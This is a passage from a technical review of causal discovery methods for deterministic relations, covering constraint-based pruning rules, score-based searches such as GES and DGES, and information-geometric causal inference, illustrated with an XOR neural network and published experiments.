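| X1 – X2 | no | 8 | deleted, given nothing |
| X1 – H1 and X2 – H1 | yes | 5 each | kept |
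| X1 – H2 and X2 – H2 | yes | 3 each | kept |
| H1 – Y | yes | 6 | kept |
| H2 – Y | yes | 3 | kept |
| X1 – Y and X2 – Y | no | 4 each | kept |
| H1 – H2 | no | 4 | kept |

Of the 80 possible tests, 45 are usable, and only one of these finds an independence. The rule therefore keeps nine of the ten possible edges: the six true ones and three false ones.

The false edges remain because all three pairs violate the guarantee's condition. A set must contain both inputs to d-separate H1 from H2, but the inputs determine both units. To d-separate an input from Y, a set must contain H1 and H2, which together determine Y.

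X1 and X2 are marginally independent, so the rule makes H1, H2 and Y all colliders between them. This gives four true arrows and two false ones, X1 → Y and X2 → Y. The edges among H1, H2 and Y are undirected. The only independence the graph implies is the true one between X1 and X2, whereas PC-stable's empty graph implies false ones. However, the graph contains very little information about how the network works.

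The nine edges that the rule returns are no evidence about whether the output Y uses one hidden unit or both. The rule would return the same edges if Y were equal to H1, so that the weight from H2 to Y was zero, or if Y were equal to H2. PCD would have the same difficulty if it recognised every relation in the network and skipped every test that these relations affect.

### The "or" rule

Exact relations are easy to recognise in a large sample, but a program can easily miss relations that have a few exceptions. *Handling almost-deterministic relationships in constraint-based Bayesian network discovery* (Rodrigues de Morais, Aussem and Corbex, 2008) addresses these relations with a method that does not need to detect them.

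Some constraint-based algorithms first list the likely neighbours of each variable, and normally connect two variables only if each is on the other's list. In an example from Rodrigues de Morais and colleagues, B and D both influence C, but B almost determines C. The list for C then contains only B, since D appears to add nothing once B is known, but the list for D still contains C. Requiring both lists to agree would lose the edge between C and D, so the researchers connect two variables if either is on the other's list.

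They compared this "or" rule with three alternatives on four standard test networks of 8 to 61 variables, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 samples and averaging over 10 runs. The first alternative was the ordinary algorithm. The second, proposed by Yilmaz and co-authors in 2002, assumes dependence whenever a test has very few degrees of freedom. The third lists variables, removes them from the data and searches again for neighbours that they had hidden. The "or" rule missed about half as many edges as the others but added slightly more false ones.

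The researchers wanted to find risk factors for nasopharyngeal cancer in a survey of 986 people in North Africa, and they considered a false risk factor less harmful than a missed one. Participants reported their diet in childhood and in adulthood, and the two answers were often nearly the same. The "or" rule kept the link between the cancer and eating home-made proteins as an adult, which a standard method missed because the two appeared independent given a set of variables that included the childhood answer.

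The "or" rule can also add false edges between variables that are not determined. In an example from Mabrouk and colleagues, Y and Z influence X, X and Z influence W, and every variable may have noise. Y and W are dependent because Y influences W through X, and they remain dependent given X because X is a collider between Y and Z. Only {X, Z} separates them. But Z is independent of Y, so it never gets onto Y's list, and the search for Y's neighbours never tests {X, Z}. W therefore stays on Y's list. The usual rule adds no edge between Y and W because Y is not on W's list, but the "or" rule adds a false one.

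In the XOR network, the "or" rule has the opposite problem. With exact probabilities, the lists for X1, X2, H2 and Y each contain only H1, so the rule produces a star around H1 with three true edges and the false edge H1 – H2. The rule can restore an edge that one of the two lists omits, but it loses the edge between X1 and H2 because neither is on the other's list.

### Information equivalence

Two variables can carry the same information about a third even if neither determines the other. A postcode and a telephone area code may each identify the city someone lives in, although people in the same city can have different postcodes or different area codes. If rainfall depends only on the city, then once one code is known, the other doesn't help predict rain.

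Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues (2013), in *Conservative independence-based causal structure learning in absence of adjacency faithfulness*, built their method around this relation, which they call information equivalence. As Mabrouk and colleagues restate it, X and Y are information equivalent with respect to Z if, for some set W of other variables, four conditions hold:

1. X and Z are dependent given W.
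2. Y and Z are dependent given W.
3. X and Z are independent given Y and W.
4. Y and Z are independent given X and W.

X and Y may be sets. When the algorithm finds an independence, it checks whether an information equivalence could explain it and, if so, keeps the edge. In the exam example, the mark and the pass are information equivalent with respect to the college place. The algorithm therefore keeps both edges to the place, one true and one false, whereas PC would delete both.

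One way to choose between two such edges is to keep the simpler relation. If the chance of a place depends on passing, it takes only two values, but if it depends on the mark, a separate value must be specified for every mark, so this criterion selects the true edge. It relies on an assumption about which mechanisms are likely, because the independences are the same for both edges.

Mabrouk and colleagues found that, in practice, independence tests often failed to reveal true information equivalences. The definition requires four correct test results, two dependences and two independences.

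In a noiseless network, the choice of W can determine whether the algorithm keeps a true edge. PC deletes the true edge X1 – H2 because X1 and H2 are independent given H1. If W is empty, X1 and H1 are not information equivalent with respect to H2, because H1 still predicts H2 when X1 is known. If W = {X2}, all four conditions hold, so the algorithm would have a reason to keep the edge. But conditions 3 and 4 then hold only because {H1, X2} and {X1, X2} each determine the whole network, so they would hold for any two variables that each determine the network together with X2.

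### Detecting determinism by entropy and pruning the surplus edges

Mabrouk and colleagues tried to keep the edges that PC wrongly deletes without adding false ones, because missing edges make a model wrong and unnecessary edges make it slow. They needed compact models for reconstructing nuclear accidents from incomplete sensor readings, and some variables in these models obey physical equations.

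Their algorithm is a version of PC for discrete data. Before it accepts an independence given Z, it computes the conditional entropy of each variable in the pair, which measures the uncertainty that remains once Z is known:

H(X | Z) = −(1/N) Σ N_xz · ln(N_xz / N_z)

N is the sample size, and the other counts are defined as for G². If Z determines X, N_xz equals N_z for every combination that occurs, so the entropy is zero. In the XOR network, H(H2 | H1) = 0, while H(H1 | H2) is about 0.57 nats. If either entropy is zero or below a small threshold, the algorithm does not use the test. The check adds little computing time because it uses counts that the G² test already needs.

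The entropy is also zero if every value of Z occurs only once in the sample, even when all the variables are noisy. Plain PC then deletes the edge, whereas this algorithm keeps it, even if it is false.

Mabrouk and colleagues prove two propositions for removing surplus edges. Both assume that determinism is the only reason for unfaithfulness and that, whenever the algorithm finds X = f(Z), every variable in Z is a direct cause of X.

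- If X = f(Z), and V is outside Z but is a neighbour of every variable in Z, the edge between X and V can go.
- If X and V are both determined, and neither appears in the function for the other, the edge between them can go.

The argument for the first proposition covers both directions of the edge. If V were a cause of X, V would add no information about X beyond Z, which already determines X. If X were a cause of V, every member of Z would also have to be a cause of V, since an arrow from V to a member of Z would create a cycle, and X would add nothing to Z as a predictor of V. In the pavement example, season is a neighbour of both rain and sprinkler, which determine wetness, so the algorithm removes the edge that Luo's rule left between season and wetness.

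Further rules point arrows into a determined variable from the variables in its function, and out of it to all its other neighbours. These rules would correct the backward arrows in the example where A determines B, but they depend heavily on the assumption about direct causes. In the robot data, an action and the position after it determine the position before it, so the rules would point an arrow from the later position to the earlier one.

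Mabrouk and colleagues tested the whole algorithm on 750 simulated datasets. They generated random graphs with 10 to 50 variables, 12 to 92 arrows and 1 to 15 determined variables, and drew 1,000 to 50,000 samples from each. Each variable had two to six possible values and at most six parents. The comparison included the "or" rule, Luo's rule with entropy for detecting determinism, and MMHC, a standard algorithm with no rules for determinism.

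The main measure was the share of true edges that each method recovered with the right direction, or correctly left undirected. The new algorithm's share was about 15% higher than the "or" rule's and about 25% higher than Luo's rule's. It also classified a larger share of all pairs correctly, though by a smaller margin. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to their rules for determined variables. But the algorithm also chooses smaller conditioning sets and finishes with a search that improves a statistical score, and they did not measure each part's contribution.

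### Why the order of pruning matters in the XOR network

The first proposition can be applied to the nine edges that remained in the XOR network. Its result depends on which functional relations the program uses and in what order.

| Relations used, in order | Edges left |
|---|---|
| Y from {H1, H2}; H1 from {X1, X2}; H2 from {X1, X2} | all six true edges and no others |
| H1 from {X1, X2}; Y from {H1, H2}; H2 from {X1, X2} | five true edges, with H1 – Y missing |
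| H1 from {X1, X2}; H2 from {X1, X2}; Y from {H1, H2} | the four edges from the inputs to H1 and H2 |
| H2 from {H1}; Y from {H1} | X1 – H1, X2 – H1, H1 – H2 and H1 – Y |

The first three rows use the network's own equations, so every variable in each function is a direct cause. In the first row, H1 and H2 are both neighbours of each input, so the program removes the false edges X1 – Y and X2 – Y. Once those are gone, the edges from H1 and H2 to Y are safe from removal. Using the relation for H1, the program removes only the false edge H1 – H2.

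In the third row, the inputs are still neighbours of Y when the program uses the relations for H1 and H2, so it removes H1 – Y and H2 – Y. It then removes X1 – Y and X2 – Y as before, which leaves Y unconnected. Y can be written as a function of the inputs or of the hidden units, so either pair of edges would be enough to predict it. The proof covers removing one pair, but removing the second is invalid because the edges that justified it are already gone.

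The program cannot select the good order unless it is given the network. It may not even find these relations, because it searches for the smallest set that determines each variable, and H1 alone determines both H2 and Y. The relations from H1 violate the assumption about direct causes, since H1 has no arrow to H2. They produce the fourth row, which is the same star around H1 that the "or" rule gives.

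The star is still a sensible summary of the data. If its arrows are X1 → H1 ← X2, H1 → H2 and H1 → Y, every independence the star implies holds exactly. For only predicting some activations from others, it is better than the true graph because it has fewer edges. But an engineer who used it to plan a change to the network would wrongly expect overwriting H1 to change H2 and overwriting H2 to leave Y unchanged.

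### Context variables in time series

The algorithms discussed so far have to discover which variables are determined, but in some applications researchers know this in advance. Günther and colleagues, for instance, know that a river catchment's label determines its altitude, and that the time step determines large-scale weather if that weather is the same for every catchment. They need the labels as stand-ins for unmeasured influences, and they want to keep altitude as a variable because, unlike a label, it can be interpreted.

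Their method avoids conditioning on a label when it tests a variable that the label determines. For datasets without a time order, it works as follows:

1. Leave out the label and test which measured context variables, such as altitude, are connected to the system variables, such as river flow.
2. Add the label and test whether it is connected to each system variable, conditioning on the context variables found in step 1 and on other system variables.
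3. Test the system variables against each other, with their context variables and labels available for conditioning.

The program never tests contexts against each other or against the label. It directs all edges from contexts to system variables, on the assumption that river flow does not affect altitude. The time-series version follows the same order but includes earlier values of the variables.

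Günther and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct graph as the numbers of datasets and time steps grow. They assume that the tests become reliable and that no unmeasured context lies between a measured context and a system variable or influences both. In simulations with five system variables and three contexts, leaving out the labels produced more false edges between system variables when some contexts were unmeasured.

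The proof also requires the system variables to have noise of their own. A language model fits this design if a researcher adds noise in the forward pass and runs each prompt many times. The prompt number is then the label, prompt length is a context variable, and the activations still vary when the label is fixed. Without noise, the prompt number determines the activations too, and no system variables remain to test.

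### When almost every conditioning set determines something

Ignoring a test is a reasonable precaution if other tests can separate the pair of variables. In a dataset with a few determined variables among many noisy ones, most pairs have such tests. But in a noiseless network, a large conditioning set usually determines all the other variables, so if PC ignores every test that uses one, it has almost no way to delete an edge.

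In a fully connected network, the problem affects every pair of unconnected units except pairs of inputs. A set that d-separates two non-input units in the same layer must contain the whole previous layer, which determines both. If the units are two or more layers apart, the set must contain a complete layer between them, which determines the later unit. Luo's rule therefore deletes only the edges between independent inputs, unless the weights produce a coincidental independence. A network with 10 inputs and three further layers of 10 units has 780 possible edges. The rule keeps 735 of them, 300 true and 435 false.

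For the 50 language-model units that identify the prompt, Luo's rule ignores every test that conditions on another unit, so it keeps all 1,225 edges, whereas PC-stable deleted them all. Neither graph depends on how the model connects the units.

The rule is more useful when each unit receives only some of the inputs. In the earlier example, the inputs P, Q and R are independent, with A = P + Q, B = P + R and C = A + 2B. PC-stable kept two of the six true edges. Luo's rule keeps all six and removes every false edge among P, Q, R, A and B. It removes A – B because P separates A from B without determining either. Its only errors are the false edges P – C, Q – C and R – C. Pruning with the relation C = A + 2B removes P – C, since P is a neighbour of both A and B, but leaves the other two.

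## Searching for the sparsest graph by score

PC builds its graph from many separate test results, and a single wrong one can remove an edge for good. Score-based methods instead rate whole graphs by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives the most common rating, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as

score(G) = ln L − ½ · d · ln N

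Here L is the highest likelihood that graph G can give the data, d is the number of free parameters in G, and N is the sample size. An edge that captures a real dependence raises L, but every edge adds parameters. With 1,000 samples, each extra parameter must raise ln L by more than 3.45 to improve the score.

A score rules out the empty graph that PC-stable returned for the XOR network. On 1,000 inputs in the expected proportions, the empty graph's log-likelihood is about 2,145 lower than the true graph's. The true graph has 14 more parameters, but the score's penalty for them is only 48.

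The standard search is Greedy Equivalence Search (GES). It starts with no edges, repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most until none raises it, and then deletes edges in the same way. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) explains that GES finds the true equivalence class from unlimited data, but only if the distribution is faithful to some graph. Exact search needs a weaker assumption than faithfulness and always finds the best-scoring graph, but it is slower. A common version is A\*, a shortest-path algorithm that uses estimates to avoid unpromising routes.

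### The sparsest Markov representation

In *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, Raskutti and Uhler (2013) call this assumption the sparsest Markov representation. It holds if the true graph satisfies the causal Markov condition and has fewer edges than every graph outside its equivalence class that also satisfies the condition.

Faithfulness implies this assumption. If the distribution is faithful, two variables joined by an edge are dependent given every conditioning set, so any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition must join them too. Such a graph with no additional edges has the same skeleton, and it must also have the same colliders, or it would imply a false independence.

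The converse is false. In Raskutti and Uhler's example, the true graph has four edges, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 and 1 → 4, and the coefficients cancel so that variables 1 and 2 are independent given 4. PC can therefore delete the edge between 1 and 2. But every graph outside the true equivalence class needs at least five edges to satisfy the Markov condition, so a search for the sparsest graph still succeeds.

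Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* that, for linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, exact search using BIC finds the true equivalence class if and only if the assumption holds. Raskutti and Uhler consider the assumption necessary for any method that uses only independences, because independences alone give no basis for choosing the true graph over an equally sparse one.

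Both papers exclude determined variables, Raskutti and Uhler by requiring a positive distribution and Ng and colleagues by requiring every noise variance to be above zero. Determinism can also make the assumption false. In the exam example, the true graph is mark → pass → place. The graph pass ← mark → place also has two edges, and it satisfies the Markov condition because pass and place are independent given the mark. The two graphs therefore tie on edges, but counting parameters selects the true one because place has a simpler relation to pass than to the mark.

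Raskutti and Uhler's own algorithm can also produce a graph that violates the Markov condition. It puts the variables in some order and draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables before the later one. It repeats this for every order and keeps the sparsest graph. With the XOR network in the order X1, X2, H1, H2, Y, it draws only X1 → H1 and X2 → H1. H2 receives no arrows because any two of the three variables before it determine it, and Y receives none for a similar reason. The resulting graph violates the Markov condition, and the algorithm's proof rules out such violations only for positive distributions. Exact search by score avoids this failure because it scores each variable's parents as a set.

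### Zero residual variance

For linear Gaussian data, Li and colleagues score each variable separately and add up the results. In their formula, where a lower score is better, a variable with k parents contributes

(n/2) · (1 + ln σ²) + λ · k · ln n

Here n is the sample size, σ² is the variance left after regressing the variable on its parents, and λ, which they set to 1, controls the penalty. If the parents determine the variable linearly, σ² is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Every graph in which the variable's parents determine it this way then has the same infinitely good score, however many unnecessary edges the graph has.

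On a computer, rounding usually leaves a tiny variance instead of zero, so the score depends on rounding errors. With 500 samples, an extra parent that reduces the variance from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³² improves the fit by about 1,150 but adds a penalty of only 6.2.

Li and colleagues replace ln σ² with ln(σ² + ξ), where ξ is a small positive constant. If ξ is 10⁻⁸, both of those variances give practically the same score, so the improvement in fit from the extra parent no longer outweighs the penalty for adding it. The constant hardly affects variables with ordinary noise. Discrete data don't need it, because a probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero.

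GES requires a score that is equal for all graphs in an equivalence class. With the constant, the score no longer meets this requirement, a side effect that Li and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose one variable records a length in metres and another records the same length in centimetres. The graphs metres → centimetres and centimetres → metres are equivalent. In each graph, the effect contributes ln ξ and the cause contributes the logarithm of its own variance. The variance is 10,000 times larger in centimetres, so metres → centimetres scores better by 4.6 for every sample.

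The same effect can add a false edge. Let V1 and V2 be independent with variance 1, and let V3 be their average. The true graph, V1 → V3 ← V2, has residual variances of 1, 1 and 0. A graph with the arrows V1 → V3, V1 → V2 and V3 → V2 has residual variances of 1, 0.25 and 0. With 500 samples, the second graph's fit is better by 347, and the penalty for its additional edge is 6.2. Li and colleagues list this kind of collider among the structures their method can identify, because V1 and V2 are independent, but that independence isn't enough to identify it with the repaired linear score.

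### Determinism-aware greedy search

Li and colleagues' algorithm, Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES), is meant to provide the benefit of exact search without running it on every variable. It has three phases.

1. **Find the deterministic clusters.** The program checks whether all the other variables together determine each variable. Those that pass form the deterministic cluster. Within it, the program looks for minimal clusters, the smallest sets of variables that satisfy a relation. Weight, height and body mass index are one example.
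2. **Run a modified GES on all variables.** If a variable's current parents determine either end of a possible edge, the program ignores the apparent independence and adds the edge. It also refuses to delete an edge on such evidence.
3. **Run exact search on the deterministic cluster and its neighbours.** This removes surplus edges left by the second phase.

Li and colleagues give an example in which V2, V3 and V4 determine V1, and the noisy variable V6 depends on V3 and V4. GES may connect V1 to V6 early because V1 carries information about V3. It then adds V2 and V4, after which adding V3 would not improve the fit. The resulting graph has three edges into V6, and no single deletion improves its score. Exact search compares whole sets of parents, so it finds the set of V3 and V4, which fits equally well with two edges.

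The program tests whether a set of variables determines another by fitting a regression and checking whether the residual variance is below 0.001. The nonlinear version uses kernel ridge regression with a regularisation constant of 10⁻¹⁰ and measures the residual on the same samples it fitted. A flexible kernel with so little regularisation can also fit noise, so a noisy variable may appear determined.

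For nonlinear relations, Li and colleagues replace BIC with a generalised score that measures how well kernel regressions predict held-out samples. They prove that, under some technical conditions, exact search with this score also succeeds if and only if the sparsest Markov representation assumption holds.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem about DGES is that, with unlimited data, the method identifies edges between noisy variables and edges that link a noisy variable to the deterministic cluster, up to Markov equivalence. The theorem does not cover edges inside the cluster. Li and colleagues explain that identifying those usually takes strong assumptions about the functions, such as the linear non-Gaussian model that Yang and colleagues use.

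The theorem assumes the causal Markov condition and the sparsest Markov representation, and that Glymour's two conditions account for every violation of faithfulness. It also limits how many members of a minimal cluster can be direct causes or undirected neighbours of a noisy variable. That number must be smaller than the cluster's size minus one.

A cluster with V3 = V1 + V2 illustrates the limit. If a noisy variable V4 depends only on V3, the sparsest graph is the right one, because replacing V3 with V1 + V2 fits equally well but gives V4 two parents instead of one. If V4 depends on V2 and V3, we can substitute V3 − V1 for V2, or V1 + V2 for V3, so three different pairs of parents fit equally well with the same number of edges.

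In a cluster of two variables, the limit allows no connections to noisy variables, so the theorem doesn't apply to the exam example or to the chain X → Y → Z that Li and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The limit is sufficient but not always necessary. If the chance of a college place depended on the exact mark, pass ← mark → place would be the only two-edge graph to satisfy the Markov condition, and exact search would find it.

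### Experiments

Li and colleagues generated random graphs with as many edges as variables and gave each graph one or two minimal clusters of at least three variables. The linear datasets had 8 to 16 variables and 100 to 2,000 samples. The nonlinear datasets had 6 to 10 variables and 50 to 250 samples, with functions such as squares and tanh. Another group of datasets used small neural networks as functions. For each setting, they ran 10 random seeds and compared DGES with ordinary GES, A\* on all variables, and DPC, their implementation of Glymour's procedure.

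The comparison covered only the edges between the cluster and the noisy variables. DGES and A\* were generally the most accurate, and GES did better than DPC. Running time rose rapidly with the number of variables for A\* and more slowly for DGES. In a further linear comparison, the method from *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) was slightly more accurate than GES but less accurate than DGES and A\*. On data without determinism, DGES matched GES but took a little longer.

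The poor results for DPC are weak evidence against constraint-based methods. Li and colleagues' version removes a variable from the conditioning set if its covariance with a tested variable is above 0.9. Covariance depends on the units, so an ordinary noisy cause can easily have a covariance above 0.9 with its effect if the variables have a large variance. Comparing variables two at a time also doesn't reveal relations among three. If V3 is the sum of two independent variables with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71.

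The larger of the two real datasets came from an open database of clinical trials that measure how the body processes drugs. After cleaning, it had 32 variables and 4,194 samples. DGES with the generalised score found three correct deterministic relations:

- body mass index, weight and height;
- the rate at which the body eliminates a drug, and the drug's half-life;
- the elimination rate, the clearance and the volume of distribution.

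The method did less well inside these clusters. It returned weight → BMI and weight → height but no arrow from height to BMI, although the formula for BMI contains height. Li and colleagues attribute this to common causes in the data, and they don't claim that the method identifies edges inside a cluster. They consider some edges elsewhere, such as the one from being healthy to having a disease, more reasonable than those from the linear score, but there is no complete correct graph to check against.

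The second dataset was a sample of 3,000 people from the 2021 US census survey, with age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted income. Adjusted income is annual income multiplied by a constant.

| Method | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 3 | Sex → Occupation ← Age; Income – Adjusted |
| GES | 6 | Sex ← Occupation – Adjusted; Income – Adjusted – Age; Income → Sex ← Adjusted |
| DGES | 5 | Sex → Occupation ← Income; Income ← Adjusted; Sex → Adjusted ← Age |

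PC loses every edge between the two income variables and the other three, because once one income is known, the other never varies. GES keeps connections between the two groups but shows both incomes influencing sex. DGES avoids that mistake and connects income to sex, age and occupation.

However, DGES connects occupation to annual income, and sex and age to adjusted income. Since each income variable determines the other, moving any of these edges to the other income variable would fit the data equally well. The two income variables form a cluster, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these edges. The useful result is that income as a whole is connected to the other variables.

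### The XOR network has a sparser graph

In the XOR network, the other four variables determine each variable. The network has no noisy variables and seven minimal clusters, including {H1, H2}, {H1, Y} and {X1, X2, H1}. The theorem about DGES therefore covers none of its edges. The second phase of DGES would keep at least nine of the ten possible edges, for the same reason as Luo's rule. The third phase would run exact search on the whole network.

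The true graph has six edges, but the four-edge star that pruning can produce also satisfies the Markov condition:

X1 → H1 ← X2, H1 → H2, H1 → Y

We can check this one variable at a time. The inputs are independent, as the graph implies. H1 determines H2 and Y, so H2 and Y are each independent of all the other variables given H1.

No graph with fewer than four edges works, because connecting five variables takes at least four, and a disconnected graph would wrongly make H1 independent of at least one other variable. No other four-edge graph works either. A connected graph with four edges has no loops, so any variable with two neighbours must separate them by itself or be a collider between two independent variables. Only H1 separates any pair by itself, and only the inputs are independent of each other.

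The true graph is therefore not the sparsest, so a search that minimises the number of edges chooses the four-edge graph instead. In practice, programs use scores that count or measure other things, so they give different results.

| Score | Best graph | True edges | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | X1 → H1 ← X2, H1 → H2, H1 → Y | 3 | 1 |
| BIC for discrete data | H1 → H2, H1 → Y, H1 → X1, X1 → X2 ← Y | 2 | 3 |
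| Linear BIC with ξ = 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 samples | X1 → H1 ← X2, H1 → H2, H1 → Y ← H2 | 4 | 1 |

The counts in the table don't depend on the directions of the arrows. The graph in the second row ties with the one that swaps X1 and X2.

BIC for discrete data penalises the number of parameters, and an edge from a variable with many values adds more parameters than an edge from a binary variable. The true graph has 20 parameters and the four-edge graph has 16. The graph in the second row has five edges but only 15 parameters, because it predicts X2 from the two binary variables X1 and Y instead of the three-valued H1. It also connects the two inputs, which are independent. Ordinary GES with this score stops at the four-edge graph because no single edge change improves the score.

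The linear score uses only covariances. Because H1 does not determine Y linearly, this score keeps the true edge H2 → Y, as the Fisher z test does, while the other two scores omit it. The linear score also replaces the two true edges from the inputs to H2 with a single false edge from H1, because H1 predicts H2 linearly as well as the two inputs do.

The XOR network also violates a weaker condition, causal minimality, under which no edge can be deleted from the true graph without violating the Markov condition. Deleting H2 → Y leaves a five-edge graph that still satisfies the Markov condition, because H1 alone determines Y. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, note that minimality can fail under determinism, but argue that it still has a practical justification if causation is about the effects of interventions. They recommend considering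 how people will use a graph when judging the method that produced it. By that standard, H2 → Y belongs in the graph, because overwriting H2 changes the output.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), who both worked on DGES, have since proposed a stricter rule for deterministic systems of yes-or-no variables. In *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities*, they argue that existing methods for such systems should remove more redundancy. In the XOR network, however, redundancy in the recorded values does not reliably indicate which connections are absent.

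### Larger networks

DGES saves time when the deterministic cluster is small. In a noiseless network, the cluster usually contains every recorded unit, so exact search has to cover them all. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, plain A\* handled up to 20 variables. They extended this to 30 by first using the inverse covariance matrix to exclude unlikely edges, and to as many as 300 by also searching small neighbourhoods separately. But the covariance matrix has no inverse for a network with exact linear relations.

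Finding the minimal clusters also takes a lot of computation. The first phase of DGES checks every subset of the cluster as a possible determining set for each variable. For 50 units, this takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ checks.

More computing power would not identify a single sparsest graph. Among the 50 language-model units that each have a different value on every prompt, each unit determines all the others, so any graph that connects them with 49 edges and no colliders satisfies the Markov condition. These graphs have 50⁴⁸, or about 10⁸¹, different skeletons, and no sparser graph satisfies the condition. A kernel-based score would break the tie by favoring smoother relations, but the choice would depend on the kernel as well as the network.

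Recent work on score-based search has mostly focused on speed and accuracy with noisy data. Ejaz and Bareinboim's version of GES is up to ten times faster than the original, and *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) also improves the greedy search, but both assume faithfulness. *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) reports fast, accurate results on linear Gaussian models with 100 variables, each with its own noise. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for discovery in time series, tests faithfulness violations caused by cancelling paths but leaves deterministic and XOR relations for a later version.

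## Inferring direction from the shape of the function

When two variables determine each other, like the two income variables in the census data, independence tests and sparsity scores cannot reliably identify which is the cause, because X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. Several other methods work without noise by examining the function connecting the variables and the distribution of its input.

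### Why additive-noise methods do not apply directly

The best-known way to infer the direction of a single edge uses noise. An additive-noise method fits Y = f(X) + E by regression, checks whether the residual E is independent of X, and repeats both steps with X and Y swapped. For most functions and distributions, the residual is independent of the input only in the true direction.

In the XOR network, this works for X1 and H1 if X2 is unrecorded. Since H1 = X1 + X2, X2 acts as the noise and is independent of X1. In the other direction, H1 determines X1 when H1 is 0 or 2, but when H1 is 1, X1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The residual therefore depends on H1, and the method gives the correct direction, X1 → H1.

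If Y is an invertible function of X with no noise, each variable predicts the other perfectly. The residuals are then zero in both directions, and a constant is independent of everything, so an additive-noise method accepts both directions. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) therefore treats this as a case that additive-noise models cannot resolve. In practice the residuals consist of regression error, as they do in kernel tests on noiseless data, so the chosen direction would depend on the regression settings.

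### Independence of cause and mechanism

Most noise-free criteria assume that the distribution of a cause and the function that produces its effect carry no information about each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in much the same way in both. If we instead predict altitude from temperature, the relation we find in one country does not hold in the other.

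They distinguish two senses in which a cause and its mechanism should be independent:

- **Influence:** changing one does not change the other.
- **Information:** knowing one tells us nothing about the other.

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) defines information by description length, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object described. Knowing the distribution of the cause should not allow a shorter description of the mechanism. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so practical methods use a computable quantity instead.

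### Information-geometric causal inference

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, which they first presented in 2010, propose such a quantity for two variables. Rescale X and Y so that both range from 0 to 1, and suppose that Y = f(X), where f is smooth and increasing. If X has density p, the postulate becomes

∫₀¹ log f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫₀¹ log f′(x) dx

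The left side is the log slope averaged over the inputs, and the right side is the log slope averaged over the whole interval. They are equal if the inputs are not concentrated in either the steep or the flat parts of the function.

The right side is never positive. The function rises by 1 over an interval of length 1, so its average slope is 1, and the average of the slope's logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average slope, which is 0. If the postulate holds, the left side, C(X→Y), is therefore negative unless f is a straight line. Exchanging X and Y replaces every slope with its reciprocal, which reverses the sign. The decision rule of information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) is to choose X as the cause if C(X→Y) is negative and Y if it is positive.

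The rule has an equivalent form in terms of differential entropy H, which is highest on [0, 1] for the uniform distribution. A function changes the entropy of its input by the average log slope, so

C(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

The variable with the lower entropy, and so the less even distribution, is taken to be the effect, on the assumption that a function usually adds its own irregularities to those already in its input.

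If Y = X² and X is uniform on [0, 1], the slope is 2x, and the integral of log 2x from 0 to 1 is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The rule correctly chooses X as the cause. In the reverse direction, the function is √y, and its slope equals the density of Y, 1/(2√y). Under Y → X, the inputs would have to be most common where the function is steepest, which is implausible under the postulate.

The same function can give the opposite answer. If X has density 2x, the inputs concentrate where the function is steep, and Y is exactly uniform. C(X→Y) is then log 2 − ½, or +0.19, and the rule wrongly identifies Y as the cause. Another version of the rule, which rescales both variables to the same variance instead of the same range, gives −0.01 and so identifies X. The choice of rescaling, which Daniušis and colleagues describe as a choice of reference distribution, can therefore determine the inferred direction.

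### How often the rule is right

Daniušis and colleagues tested the rule on simulated pairs, using 1,000 samples and 100 repetitions for each combination of input distribution and function. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in some of their noise-free tests. The random curves combine five smooth steps at random positions.

| Inputs on [0, 1] | √x | x² | Random curves |
|---|---|---|---|
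| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Concentrated near 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Concentrated near the middle | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Concentrated near 1 | 100 | 0 | 85 |

The rule fails completely when the inputs concentrate at the steep end of a simple function. When the function is more irregular, the inputs are less likely to concentrate where it is steep. Even a small irregularity can help. The rule was right about 90% of the time for Y = X + 0.005·sin(40X), which is almost a straight line.

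On 51 real pairs with known directions, the rule was right for 78% with the uniform reference distribution and 76% with a Gaussian one. An additive-noise method made no errors but reached a decision on only 20% of the pairs. The rule was also applied to water levels at 22 German cities along the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones. Of the 231 pairs of cities, it was right for 189 (82%) with the uniform reference and 193 (84%) with the Gaussian one.

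A larger evaluation was less favourable. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) tested IGCI on 100 real pairs from 37 datasets and on several sets of simulated pairs. With the uniform reference, every version of IGCI was close to chance on the simulated data. With the Gaussian reference, accuracy ranged from below chance to over 90%, depending on how the data had been generated. On the real pairs, the original versions did better than chance but fell short of the roughly 80% that Janzing and co-authors had reported in 2012. With the uniform reference, adding a small amount of noise removed their advantage over chance.

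Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger collection of pairs and a more conservative weighting explain the lower accuracy on real data. They call the remaining success of some versions "somewhat of a mystery". One of the best versions only calculated the ratio of each variable's standard deviation to its range and chose the variable with the smaller ratio as the effect. After correcting for the 37 methods they compared, they estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 pairs to be statistically significant. Because many pairs came from the same dataset, their collection counted as only 37 pairs.

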